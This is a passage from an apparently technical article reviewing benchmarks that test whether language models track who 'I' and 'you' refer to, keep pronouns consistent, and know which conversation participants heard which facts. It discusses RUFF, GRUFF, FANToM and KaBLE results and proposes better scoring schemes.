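Anyone who reuses the dataset should check its answer key first. In the published sample items for "you" and "tomorrow", the labels of the two options are swapped. This may be only a printing error, but if the scoring had the same mistake, right answers would have counted as wrong. That is unlikely for "you", because the models scored higher when the story supported the answer that counted as right. For "tomorrow", the story made almost no difference to the scores, so we can't tell from them whether the scoring was affected. Under either key, it would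 be a problem that the models stuck to one answer regardless of the story.

Two related kinds of question also depend on who "I" is, but they test something else as well. The GroupMemBench questions that refer to the asker only as "my" require a search through old messages, and "Do I believe" questions, which a later section covers, are about the speaker's beliefs.

### Why the answer key depends on the language

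Translating this test can make its answers wrong. In Turkish, "I" can refer to the person whose thoughts the speaker is reporting, even without quotation marks, depending on the type of clause. If the clause has an ordinary tensed verb, as in "Burak thinks I graduated", "I" may mean Burak or the speaker, and listeners decide from the context. If the speaker turns the verb into a noun, roughly "Burak believes in my having graduated", "my" can only refer to the speaker.

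*Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) has 156 questions on this contrast. Its design also has four cells, but it crosses the story with the type of clause instead of with quotation. The right answer is the other person only when the verb is ordinary and the story favours that person. In the other three cells, it is the speaker.

GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions with ordinary verbs correctly, but only 55% of those in which "I" had to be the speaker. A model that ignored the grammar and always followed the story would get similar scores, 100% and 50%. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the story influenced GPT-4's choices and the type of clause had no significant effect. GPT-4 had therefore probably not learned the rule, and it scored 88% on the questions with ordinary verbs because following the story gave the right answer there.

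Its average of 72% was also below the 75% that a program would get by always answering "the speaker". Cohere's Aya, a model trained on 101 languages, averaged 76%, barely above that level. These models are now very old, so their scores matter less than the problem with the tests' design. Following the story lowers a model's score on the English test but raises it on half of the Turkish test.

### Keeping track of "he", "she" and "they"

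The second kind of test measures pronoun fidelity, which means continuing to use the pronoun that the text introduced for each person. The best-known test is RUFF, which Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) presented in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. Each item follows a three-part template.

1. An introduction links a person to a pronoun: "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full."
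2. Up to five distractor sentences follow about someone else, who has a different pronoun. The first one names this person, as in "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." Any others use only the pronoun.
3. The last sentence returns to the first person and leaves a blank: "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." The right answer is "her".

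The last sentence has to rule out the other person. A taxpayer wouldn't charge for preparing tax returns, so the blank must refer to the accountant. An item such as "Ben said that ___ had the file" would not work, because "she" would also be a good answer if Carol might have had it.

RUFF covers 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe". For most models, Gautam and colleagues filled the blank with a pronoun from each set and took the version the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. Each of the two people who filled in 600 of the items got 99.8% right.

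The researchers tested 37 models, the newest from the Llama 2 family of 2023. Without distractors, all of them did better than guessing, and the best reached 95% accuracy. One distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B got only 37% right. Models that write text from left to right, as today's chat models do, got steadily worse with each added sentence. Models that read a whole passage in both directions did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added.

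Even without distractors, models scored highest with "he", lower with "she", and lowest with "they" and "xe". A test that used only "he" would have overstated the models' accuracy with pronouns.

RUFF has a serious flaw, which Gautam and colleagues point out. The right answer is always the first pronoun in the passage, so a program that simply copied it would get every item right. The models in the study clearly weren't doing this consistently, because distractors would then have made no difference. But a newer model might, especially if the prompt contained a few solved examples. For this reason, Gautam and colleagues advise against using the items as examples or for training. A new test should put the other person first in half of its items.

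The items also allow a second kind of copying, because the introduction uses the pronoun in the same form that the blank requires. A model can fill the blank in "her charges" by repeating "her" from "her stomach". An item that introduced the accountant with "she" and left a blank for "her" would be harder, because the model would have to identify the accountant's pronoun and choose the right form of it.

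### Whether reasoning or grammar makes the task easier

Prompting older models to write out their reasoning before answering made them worse at RUFF, even though it gave them the chance to list who uses which pronoun. Training models to reason seems to work better. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six Qwen and Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning in mathematics, code and logic. This training raised accuracy by 31% in relative terms across six pronoun tests, including RUFF with no distractor and with one. Most of the trained models still scored only slightly above chance on the tests where chance is a meaningful baseline.

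Better tracking of people explains only part of the gain. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions and often gave incomplete answers or none. These failures almost disappeared after DeepSeek's training. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, could already follow instructions, and its performance on RUFF without distractors got worse after DeepSeek's training. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did. A fair test of reasoning should therefore start with a model that already follows instructions.

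Grammar might also help. In German, the article and noun usually show a person's gender. "Die Tierärztin" is a female vet, so "sie" ("she") is the right pronoun even if the text never uses one for her. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), a German version of RUFF, tests whether these extra cues protect models from distraction. It tested seven models, and the largest were Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and a German model of the same size.

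When the models saw only the last sentence, they chose "er" ("he") and "sie" almost perfectly, so they could match the pronouns to the nouns. Distractors still lowered their accuracy sharply. This is stronger evidence of distraction than the English result, because a model that failed to use the introduction could still have answered correctly from the noun in the last sentence.

Most of the errors repeated the distractor's pronoun. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share that did so rose from 72% with one distractor to 84% with five. These shares probably overstate the distractors' influence a little, because models almost never chose two of the test's pronouns, the newer "en" and "xier", unless the text had used them. When the right answer was "er" and the distractor used "sie", a model that made a mistake would almost always choose "sie", so some of those errors would have matched the distractor's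 pronoun anyway.

Averaged over all numbers of distractors, German accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", which is not a significant difference. English models did better with "he" than with "she", so the gender cues in German may have removed that gap. Accuracy for "xier" was similar at 66.7% but varied much more, and accuracy for "en" was only 23.5%. A German test therefore needs separate scores for each pronoun as much as an English one does.

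### Three causes of a wrong pronoun

A wrong pronoun can have several causes, and a good item shows which one is likely. Gautam and colleagues first gave each model the last sentence alone to see which pronoun it chose for an accountant or a nurse. They then sorted its errors in the full items by whether the model had repeated the distractor's pronoun, gone back to the pronoun it chose without context, or chosen something else. They left out cases where the first two pronouns were the same, because those two causes could not be told apart. Together, the first two causes explained 74–93% of the remaining errors.

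*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to separate three ways of choosing a pronoun. Binding uses the pronoun the text linked to the person, recency uses the last pronoun in the text, and stereotype uses the pronoun people associate with the occupation. One item refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". It ends with the technician saying that ___ had completed the repair. Binding predicts "they", recency predicts "she" and stereotype predicts "he".

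If the customer had been a "he", recency and stereotype would both have predicted "he", and that answer would no longer have revealed the cause. Even the original version has a gap, because "they" is also the first pronoun in the passage. Swapping the first two sentences closes it:

| Order of the sentences | Binding | Recency | Stereotype | First pronoun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technician ("they"), then customer ("she") | they | she | he | they |
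| Customer ("she"), then technician ("they") | they | they | he | she |

A model that answers "they" both times cannot have relied on any one of the three shortcuts alone. If it answers "she" and then "they", it is probably copying the last pronoun. If it answers "they" and then "she", it is probably copying the first. A model could produce any of these patterns by chance on one pair, so a test needs many pairs, with different occupations and with the pronouns swapped between the two people.

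Trinley and colleagues also examined the internal activity of ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, all trained to follow instructions but not to reason before answering. They ran a model on one passage, copied part of its internal activity into its run on another passage, and checked whether its answer changed as binding, recency or stereotype would predict. In the six models where they did this most thoroughly, they found signs of all three. Recency was clearly separate, while binding and stereotype overlapped, perhaps because both connect a pronoun to an occupation.

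Trinley and colleagues then combined recency, stereotype and binding in a formula and compared its predictions with the probabilities the models gave to "he", "she" and "they". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered the score most. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Leaving out binding often changed little, and for OLMo 2 13B it raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. They conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

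That conclusion may be too strong. A formula that included only binding still scored between 0.86 and 0.98 for nine of the ten models, so the measure doesn't separate the explanations very sharply. The probabilities also came from runs in which the researchers had altered the model's internal activity, and such runs may differ from ordinary use. It seems safer to conclude that all three influence the answer and that their importance varies from model to model. A tester without access to a model's internals can still learn a lot from which wrong pronoun the model chooses.

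All of the pronoun results so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier. No published results turned up for a 2026 model on the English Indexical Dataset, RUFF or GRUFF. Current models probably do better, since several of them almost never made the omniscient errors that older kinds of model often made in Zhang's 2026 study. But that study tested something else, and the 34-point fall may not hold for current models. The test could be rerun on them at little expense.

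### What a fill-in-the-blank score misses

RUFF and *GRUFF* mostly measure which pronoun a model gives the highest probability in a sentence someone else wrote, but users see text the model writes itself. To check whether the two kinds of measurement match, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, converted three pronoun tests, including RUFF, so that each could be scored by probability or by the text a model generates. They ran the tests on six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The two methods gave different results on 20.2% of items.

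Some of this disagreement comes from a crude way of scoring free text. The automatic method assumed that the first pronoun the model wrote referred to the person in question, but sometimes it referred to someone else or, in the case of "them", to things. The method also missed errors later in the text. The researchers also let the models' wording vary at random, so the same model could be right in one attempt and wrong in the next. The 20.2% is therefore not the share of cases in which a model can identify the right pronoun but fails to write it.

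Two of the researchers also read 2,400 of the generated texts and sorted each into one of three categories: the right pronoun throughout, a wrong pronoun anywhere, or no pronoun at all. They agreed on 96% of a sample that both read. The third category mattered because models often repeated a name or occupation instead of using a pronoun. Such a text has no pronoun errors, but it doesn't show that the model knew the right pronoun.

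### Coding errors in summaries

Meeting summaries test a model on first- and second-person pronouns as well as third-person ones. To report Ben's promise "I'll send you the slides", the model has to work out who "I" and "you" are, then refer to both in the third person so that a reader can tell them apart.

*Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (She, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes errors that the researchers coded by hand in models' summaries of 150 messenger chats. One category covered participants that a summary added, left out or swapped, and another covered pronouns that referred to the wrong person. In one chat, Maya asks Boris to bring in the washing. Boris isn't at home and promises to tell Brian to do it. When the researchers asked who would bring in the clothes, ChatGPT answered "Boris".

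| Author of the summaries | Summaries with a participant error | Summaries with a pronoun error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| People | 2.7% | 3.3% |

These figures are useful mainly as history. With 150 summaries, 3.3% is five and 5.3% is eight, so ChatGPT made pronoun errors in only three more summaries than people did. The human figures also come from an earlier study of the same chats, with different annotators. Still, the comparison shows why a test should include summaries written by people. Without them, a reader might take GPT-4's 3.3% as a weakness of the model, when people had the same error rate.

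A rate per summary also ignores how many chances for error each summary had. One wrong pronoun among two is much worse than one among twenty, but both count as one faulty summary. A model could even lower its rate by writing very little. It is better to count errors per opportunity, meaning per place in the text where the error could have occurred.

The following scheme does this with three codes. Suppose that in a meeting Amy offers to bring the projector and book the room. Ben promises to send Carol the slides, and Amy promises to tell Carol when Carol is due to speak. A model writes this summary: "Ben will bring the projector. He will send Carol the slides, and he will book the room. Amy will tell Carol when she is due to speak."

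| Code | When it applies | What counts as an opportunity | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person swapped | The summary names one participant where the transcript supports another | Each use of a participant's name | 1 of 4: "Ben" will bring the projector |
| Wrong referent | A pronoun clearly points to the wrong participant | Each pronoun that stands for a participant | 1 of 3: the second "he" points to Ben, but Amy will book the room |
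| Unclear referent | A pronoun could point to more than one participant, and the summary doesn't settle which | Each pronoun that stands for a participant | 1 of 3: "she" could be Amy or Carol |

Of the first two codes, "swapped person" applies to a wrong name and "wrong referent" to a wrong pronoun. The codes describe the error, not its cause. In the example, the model may have misidentified Ben as the person who offered to book the room, or it may just have continued with the same subject. A follow-up question such as "Who will book the room?" can help distinguish these causes.

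Coders should first read the summary without the transcript and write down whom each pronoun seems to refer to, because someone who already knows that Carol is due to speak will hardly notice that "she" is unclear. Then they can compare their notes with the transcript. If the transcript doesn't settle who did something, they should leave that mention out of the count, as Gautam's instructions do with questions that have no clear answer. Two people should code at least part of the material independently. In Gautam's study, two annotators gave the same code to 86% of answers, with a kappa of 0.81, using categories that also separated ambiguous answers from wrong ones.

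Omissions don't fit these three codes and need a separate count. If a summary leaves Carol out altogether, there is no mention of her to mark as wrong. The coders can first list the main commitments in the transcript and the people involved, then check which of them the summary omits. Rates from this scheme are not directly comparable with those of She and colleagues, who put omissions in the same category as swapped participants.

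A model can also use the wrong pronoun for the right person. Suppose Carol uses "she" and the summary reads "Carol will give his talk on Friday". A reader may think that she is giving Ben's talk, and the code is then wrong referent. If the rest of the summary makes it obvious that the talk is Carol's own, the reader still knows who is meant, but the model has failed at pronoun fidelity. A tester who wants to measure this should record it under a fourth code, counting the same pronouns as opportunities.

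The results should give the number of opportunities for error as well as the error rates. A model that repeats every name will use few pronouns and perhaps make no pronoun errors, but its summary may be tiresome to read. In the example, four names and three pronouns are too few to support any percentage, and even a long summary may contain only a dozen pronouns. Testers therefore have to add up the counts over many meetings, including some with several people who share a pronoun, because "he" and "she" can hardly be unclear in a meeting between one man and one woman.

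## Testing who knows what

Testing whether a model keeps track of who knows what requires a reliable record of who heard each piece of information.

### Building a knowledge table

1. List the facts. Each should be a single piece of information that someone discloses at one identifiable point.
2. Record who was present at that point, using the lines in which people join or leave.
3. Make a table of people against facts, and mark whether each person stated, heard or missed each fact.
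4. Add what each person now believes, and write the questions from the table.

For the call in the first section, the table looks like this:

| Dev's announcement | Dev | Amy | Ben | Carol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room 1 | stated | heard | heard | heard |
| Room 2 | stated | heard | heard | missed |
| Room 3 | stated | heard | missed | heard |
| Where this person now thinks the meeting is | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 3 |

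The last row keeps the earlier assumption that everyone believes the latest announcement they heard. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that a belief lasts until something changes it. Its method reconstructs a story event by event as each character experienced it.

A column gives a question about one person's belief, such as "Where does Ben think the meeting is?" (Room 2). A row gives a question about everyone, such as "Who knows that Dev named Room 2?" (Dev, Amy and Ben). A cell gives a yes-or-no question, such as "Does Carol know that Dev named Room 2?" (no). The wording needs care, because "Who thinks the meeting is in Room 2?" has a different answer (only Ben) from the row question above.

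The table also shows which questions can reveal an omniscient error. Only Ben's current belief differs from the last announcement, so a model that always names the last room would be right about the other three people. Carol also missed an announcement, but she came back in time to hear about Room 3, so her current belief matches the last announcement. Only a question about the second announcement can show whether the model accounted for her absence.

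Someone who was absent may still learn what was said. Amy might tell Carol about Room 2 later, and in a written group chat Carol could scroll up. If Dev had said "It's moved again, to Room 3", Carol could have worked out that there had been an earlier change, though not which room it involved. The tester can rule out these possibilities in the instructions, or mark the cell as unclear and not ask about it.

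People also learn by looking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) includes an item in which Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view, so he has no reason to look on the chest. All five model configurations tested got this wrong. One, Claude, called it a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. A table that recorded only who was in the room when Lin moved the flower would lead to the same mistake.

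Testers also need a rule for who hears what when people join or leave a conversation. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) labelled every line in a set of conversations with the people who heard it, counting each person as a listener from when they joined until they left. In one conversation, Gianna says she has to change for a meeting, Sara and Javier say goodbye, and Sara then asks Javier a question. The researchers counted Gianna as hearing both goodbyes but not the question. Two of them agreed on the criteria before one labelled the data, and their labels matched on all 20 samples they compared. A tester can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping important facts a few lines away from any arrival or departure.

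### Three kinds of question about one fact

FANToM, the 2023 benchmark with the conversation about Linda's dog, applies much the same procedure to 256 conversations, with about 10,000 questions. Kim and colleagues had one language model write small talk in which people come and go. Each time someone joined, GPT-4 listed what the others had said before that point and never repeated later. Repeated information was left out because the latecomer would have heard it.

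GPT-4 then wrote questions about the missed information and answered each one twice, once using the part of the conversation the latecomer missed and once using the part they heard. Crowd workers checked the results, and the researchers removed about 8.6% of the question sets. Some of the remaining answers are open to dispute, as the section on ruling out other explanations describes.

In one FANToM conversation, while Gina is away, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through CrossFit by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns, the three discuss workout music, and Anna says that upbeat songs motivate her. FANToM includes three kinds of question about this conversation, each in two formats.

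| Kind of question | Example | Right answer | Formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | How does Gina think Anna motivated herself? | By listening to upbeat songs | Choice of two answers; free text |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to "How did Anna motivate herself?" | Sabrina and Anna | List of names; yes or no for each person |
| Information access | Who knows that Anna reminded herself why she wanted to get fit? | Sabrina and Anna | List of names; yes or no for each person |

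For the answerability question, the model has to find out how Anna motivated herself before it can decide who knows. The information-access question includes that fact, so the model only has to decide who heard it. A model that fails the first question and passes the second may have had trouble finding the fact rather than keeping track of the people. For belief questions, Kim and colleagues made sure that the wrong answer shares more words with the conversation than the right one does, so a model that copies the most relevant passage will get them wrong.

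All the formats depend on who is aware of the information, as Kim (2023) explains in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* A model that keeps track of this should do about equally well on all of them. FANToM's strict "All" score applies this idea by counting a set of questions as correct only if the model gets every answer right, excluding the free-text belief question. A model that gives the right belief for Gina but then lists her among the people who know the fact gets no credit for the set.

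### Strict scores from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, GPT-4 had a strict score of 12.3%, which rose to 26.6% when it was asked to think step by step. When Kim and colleagues tested the same named version again in October, it scored 4.1% without that instruction and 14.8% with it. Results from commercial models should therefore include the date of the test.

Scores were much higher in a 2026 rerun. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The table also includes 2025 results that de Haan and colleagues reprint.

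| Tested | Published | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (June version of the test) | 2023 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 37.9% |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 67.4% |
| People | 2023 | 87.5% |

The first and last model results are not strictly comparable. The rerun used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, chosen to keep a similar mix of accessible and inaccessible facts, kinds of belief and conversation lengths. It also replaced the original automatic scoring with a language model, gpt-5.4-nano. Word matching can misread an answer such as "Sabrina and Anna, but not Gina", so the new grader may have accepted some answers that the old scoring would have rejected, and it may also have made its own mistakes.

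These changes are unlikely to explain a rise of 55 points. A separate study's results from 2025 already show a large improvement. GPT-4o, which does not think before answering, scored about the same as GPT-4 had in 2023, while DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, which do think first, scored more than three times as high. De Haan and colleagues suggest that thinking makes models more consistent, which would matter most on a test where one wrong answer fails the whole set. But thinking was not enough on its own, since the smaller o3-mini also thinks before answering and never scored above 1.9%, even at its highest setting.

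The human score needs at least as much caution. Eleven students answered 32 sets in total and got 28 right, which gives the 87.5%. With so few sets, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because they skipped the yes-or-no questions that models had to get right. Kim and colleagues considered those questions redundant for people who had already answered the lists. People were probably still ahead of GPT-5.5, but perhaps by less than the 20 points in the table. GPT-5.5 is also no longer among the newest models.

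### Why lists are harder than either-or questions

In the June 2023 test, GPT-4 chose the correct belief from two options 73.3% of the time, but gave a fully correct list of the people who could answer a question only 37.8% of the time. The models in the 2026 rerun also did much better on the two-choice questions than on the lists. The students scored 93.8% on the two-choice questions and 90.6% on the lists, so the format made little difference to them.

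This is partly because lists are harder to guess correctly. A guess between two beliefs is right half the time, whereas four names allow 16 possible lists, counting the empty one. FANToM gives no partial credit, so one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. The options in a two-choice question may also help the model. An option such as "Kailey does not know the breed" signals that Kailey's knowledge is in question. When asked to list everyone who knows, the model has to check each person without such a reminder.

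The yes-or-no questions help separate these explanations. They cover the same people as the lists, one at a time, and GPT-4 scored 85.9% on them. With nearly four people per set, and if errors were independent, a model with that accuracy on each person would get everyone right a little over half the time. GPT-4's 37.8% is well below that. The comparison is rough because FANToM reports the yes-or-no results as an F1 score instead of plain accuracy. Still, it suggests that strict marking is only part of the difficulty and that models also make more mistakes when they have to name people unprompted.

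To test whether a model will leave someone out of an email, a tester should ask it for a list of people, because addressing an email requires one. Yes-or-no questions are more useful for finding out which person the model is wrong about. A test with only two-choice questions will make most models look better than they are at either task.

### Two opposite errors in a list

A wrong list can have a name too many or a name too few, and the two errors have different causes.

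The first mistake is to assume that latecomers know what was said before they joined. In a conversation from the 2026 rerun, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel then joins and talks about an experience of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 made an ordinary omniscient error by treating Nathaniel as if he had heard Josue's story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group.

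The second error is to require explicit proof that a listener heard. In another conversation, Tatianna tells Cheyenne, Jada and Cash how she uses her experience of overcoming challenges to help others. Jada replies that this turns a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is there for the whole exchange, but GPT-5.5 was too cautious about what he knew, as though he had to comment on it first. The models in the rerun fairly persistently left people out of lists in this way.

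In 2023, by contrast, most wrong lists included someone who did not know the fact. Asking models to think step by step reduced these errors, but for most models it increased the number of people wrongly left out. An instruction such as "don't assume that everyone knows" could well have the same effect. The strict score would hardly show this trade-off because it treats both errors alike, so testers should count added and missing names separately.

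One question about the call, "Who knows that Dev named Room 2?", can test for both errors. A model that includes Carol has wrongly counted her as knowing something she missed. A model that leaves out Amy may be doing so because she never says anything. To confirm this, the test can add a matched version in which Amy answers "Got it" after the announcement. If the model lists her only in that version, it is relying on her reply instead of her presence.

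The instructions should state that everyone on the call hears and understands everything said while they are there, so that a model that leaves Amy out is clearly wrong. Without that rule, a cautious model could reasonably decline to assume she was listening, since people in real meetings get distracted.

### Asking the model to fill in the table

A tester can ask the model to produce the table instead of deriving questions from it. This separates working out who heard each line from working out what they believe as a result, which a belief question tests together.

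Jung and colleagues tested the steps separately on eight models from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly named everyone who heard a given line of the FANToM conversations for 92.6% of lines on average, and did about equally well whether or not someone had missed something. But even with the correct list of listeners for every line, they did badly on questions about people who had missed something, hardly better than without the list. Most of these models' errors therefore came from the second step, applying the fact that a person was absent.

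The researchers got better results when the model identified the lines that the person in question had not heard, software deleted them, and the model answered from the rest. Shortening the transcript also shows whether later information caused an error. If a model puts Ben in Room 3 when it has the whole transcript, but in Room 2 when the transcript stops at his departure, the later announcement caused the error. If it is wrong both times, the cause is something else. A correct answer from the shortened transcript doesn't show that the model can separate Ben's knowledge from its own, an ability covered in the next section.

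In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models write out what every character in a short story believes, then classify supplied beliefs in seven ways. One of these was whether the information was private, shared by some characters or known to all. Accuracy on this classification ranged from 56% to 75% across ten models, while the best models got about 86% of all labels right. In some stories, models wrongly credited an absent character with knowing about an event but still answered every ordinary question correctly, because none of those questions depended on the mistake.

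The exact percentages depend on an answer key written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The key matched human labels 94% of the time, but that check covered only 21 stories. The examples in which a model answers correctly but gives a wrong account of who knew what are more persuasive than the averages, because a reader can check them against the story.

Testers should score the cells where a person missed something separately. In the call, a model that marked everyone as having heard everything would get ten of the 12 cells right, or 83%, without identifying who was absent. Testers should also request the table in a separate conversation from the belief questions, because writing it out first may help the model answer them.

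### Actions that depend on impossible knowledge

All of these questions mention knowledge or belief, which gives the model a hint about what to pay attention to. In practice, an assistant drafting a message to Ben will not get a reminder to consider what he has heard. In January 2026, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind GroupMemBench) removed this hint in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, which uses two tasks.

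One type of test has the model predict what a character will do. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside an injured person whom Mark can't see. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model must predict whether he will look for Rufus or call 911. The reader knows about the injured person but Mark doesn't, so the correct answer is that he will look for Rufus.

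In the second task, the model reads a longer story and decides whether it is logically consistent. In half of the 1,000 stories, a character says or does something that depends on information the character couldn't have. GPT-5 wrote these faults into summaries of published stories, and people checked them and deleted phrases that would have given the answer away, such as "not knowing the injured person in the brush".

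| Task | Chance | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude Opus 4.5 (best model) | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the next action | 50% | 63% | 71% | 92% |
| Detect the inconsistency | 50% | 57% | 66% | 76% |

The human figures are approximate because they come from two people who answered 50 questions per task. The gap on the first task is still wide, and story length is unlikely to explain it, since that task's stories average only 98 words.

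Telling the models to consider what the characters knew raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on both tasks. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't understand how actions depend on knowledge. For the part of the gap that the reminder closed, it seems more likely that the models could work out what a character knew but often didn't recognise that they needed to. With the reminder, the best score for predicting actions was 84%, still below that of people who had received no reminder.

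Storytelling habits could explain some of the remaining errors. The injured person in the bushes is the most striking thing in Mark's story, and an experienced reader expects the plot to return to it. Zhang gave a similar explanation for characters who used speech they could not hear. A tester could check this by rewriting the story as a security report. The answer format seems to matter little here. When the models wrote their own prediction instead of choosing between two, most scores changed by only a few points. The difficulty of FANToM's list questions therefore doesn't extend to every question without answer options.

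The detection task is harder to interpret because a model can fail it in several ways. GPT-4o classified 91% of the sound stories correctly but only 9% of the faulty ones, because it called nearly everything consistent. Gemini 3 Pro erred in the other direction, classifying 23% of the sound stories and 92% of the faulty ones correctly. Their averages, 50% and 56%, don't show this difference. A model may also miss the relevant sentence in a story of almost 600 words. To check, the researchers highlighted the two conflicting events and asked the models to identify the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's score for locating it rose only from 0.14 to 0.19, but it reached 0.47 when they also told the model to look for impossible knowledge. GPT-5 therefore had more trouble recognising what was wrong with the passage than finding it.

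Both tasks work with the meeting example. Instead of asking where Ben thinks the meeting is, a tester can say that he wants to be on time and ask which room he will go to. For the detection task, the account could end with Ben walking straight to Room 3, and the tester could ask whether anything in it doesn't make sense. The test should still include direct questions, because a model that answers them correctly and yet sends Ben to Room 3 can track what he knows but fails to use it unprompted.

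### When two people see different things

A knowledge table assumes that everyone who hears a sentence understands it in the same way, but this assumption fails if people have different information. In the Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations, one person describes a route on a map and another tries to draw it on a slightly different map. Some landmarks appear twice on one map and once on the other. When the first person mentions "the vast meadow", both may be sure which meadow it is but have different ones in mind.

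Such misunderstandings occurred in only 1.8% of 13,077 references to landmarks, but in 12% of references to landmarks that appeared twice on one map. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, June 2026) used these conversations to test whether models detect problematic references better with one person's map or with both. The study gave GPT-5, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4-Scout the conversation up to each of 200 references, half of them problematic.

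All three models did far better when given only the map of the person giving directions than when given both maps. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were higher by 0.47 to 0.69. Taken at face value, this means that the second map made the models worse at detecting misunderstandings.

But the models answered a different question in each version. With both maps, they had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark. With one map, they had to say whether the description was ambiguous on that map, and the answer key recorded whether the landmark appeared there twice. Counting meadows on one map is much easier than comparing two people's interpretations. The answer keys also differed on some of the 100 problematic cases. In 57 of them, the listener had not settled on any landmark, which did not count as a misunderstanding in the version with both maps. The large difference is therefore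 weak evidence about the value of a single viewpoint.

A second experiment in the study made a fairer comparison. The model identified the landmark the words referred to on each map separately, and the method reported a problem if the two results differed. With separate maps, both GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B caught all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers later cleared up. With both maps at once, GPT-5 caught 12 and Gemma-4 caught five.

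This supports the method for the smaller model, but a difference of one case is almost no evidence about GPT-5. The count also leaves out false alarms, so a program that reported a problem every time would have caught all 13 too. A better test would use the same question and answer key in every condition and include enough references without problems to measure false alarms.

The study's main contribution is to identify a kind of error that testers can't find just by tracking who was present. Suppose Dev tells Ben to meet "in the room by the lift", but Dev's floor plan shows one lift and Ben's shows two. An ordinary knowledge table would mark Ben as informed because he heard the whole sentence, yet he might go to the wrong room. The table needs another row for what each person takes the words to mean. A tester can ask the model what Dev means, given Dev's plan, and which rooms Ben might think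 he means, given Ben's plan. The tester can then give the model both plans and ask whether Ben can be sure where to go. If the model answers the first two questions correctly but says yes to the third, its error lies in comparing the two views.

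## Testing whether a model separates its own knowledge from other people's

In the call between Dev, Amy, Ben and Carol, every relevant fact comes from the transcript. But a model also has knowledge from its training, and it can confuse this with what the user believes. If a user says "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains", the model may know this is a myth, but the user still believes it. A model can also act as if it knew what happened in its absence.

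### Why a fact-check is the wrong answer

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of the first error, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). It uses 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history and medicine. Half are facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half are versions with a detail changed to make them false. Putting each sentence into 13 templates produces 13,000 questions. The model answers each one "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The table shows six of the templates, with "p" standing for the sentence.

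| Question | Accepted answer if p is true | Accepted answer if p is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or undeterminable | Yes or undeterminable |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
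| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | Yes or undeterminable | No set answer |

"Do I believe that p?" is a question about the user's belief. The user has just said that they believe p, so the answer is yes even if p is false, just as Ben thinks the meeting is in Room 2 wherever it really is. A model that answers "no" because p is false has answered the question in the top row instead.

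Nguyen and Salim (2026) give an example in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. A user says they suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, then asks whether they suppose this. Gemma 3 12B correctly points out that the pope was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, but wrongly answers "no", even though the user has just said that they suppose it.

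### "I believe" and "James believes"

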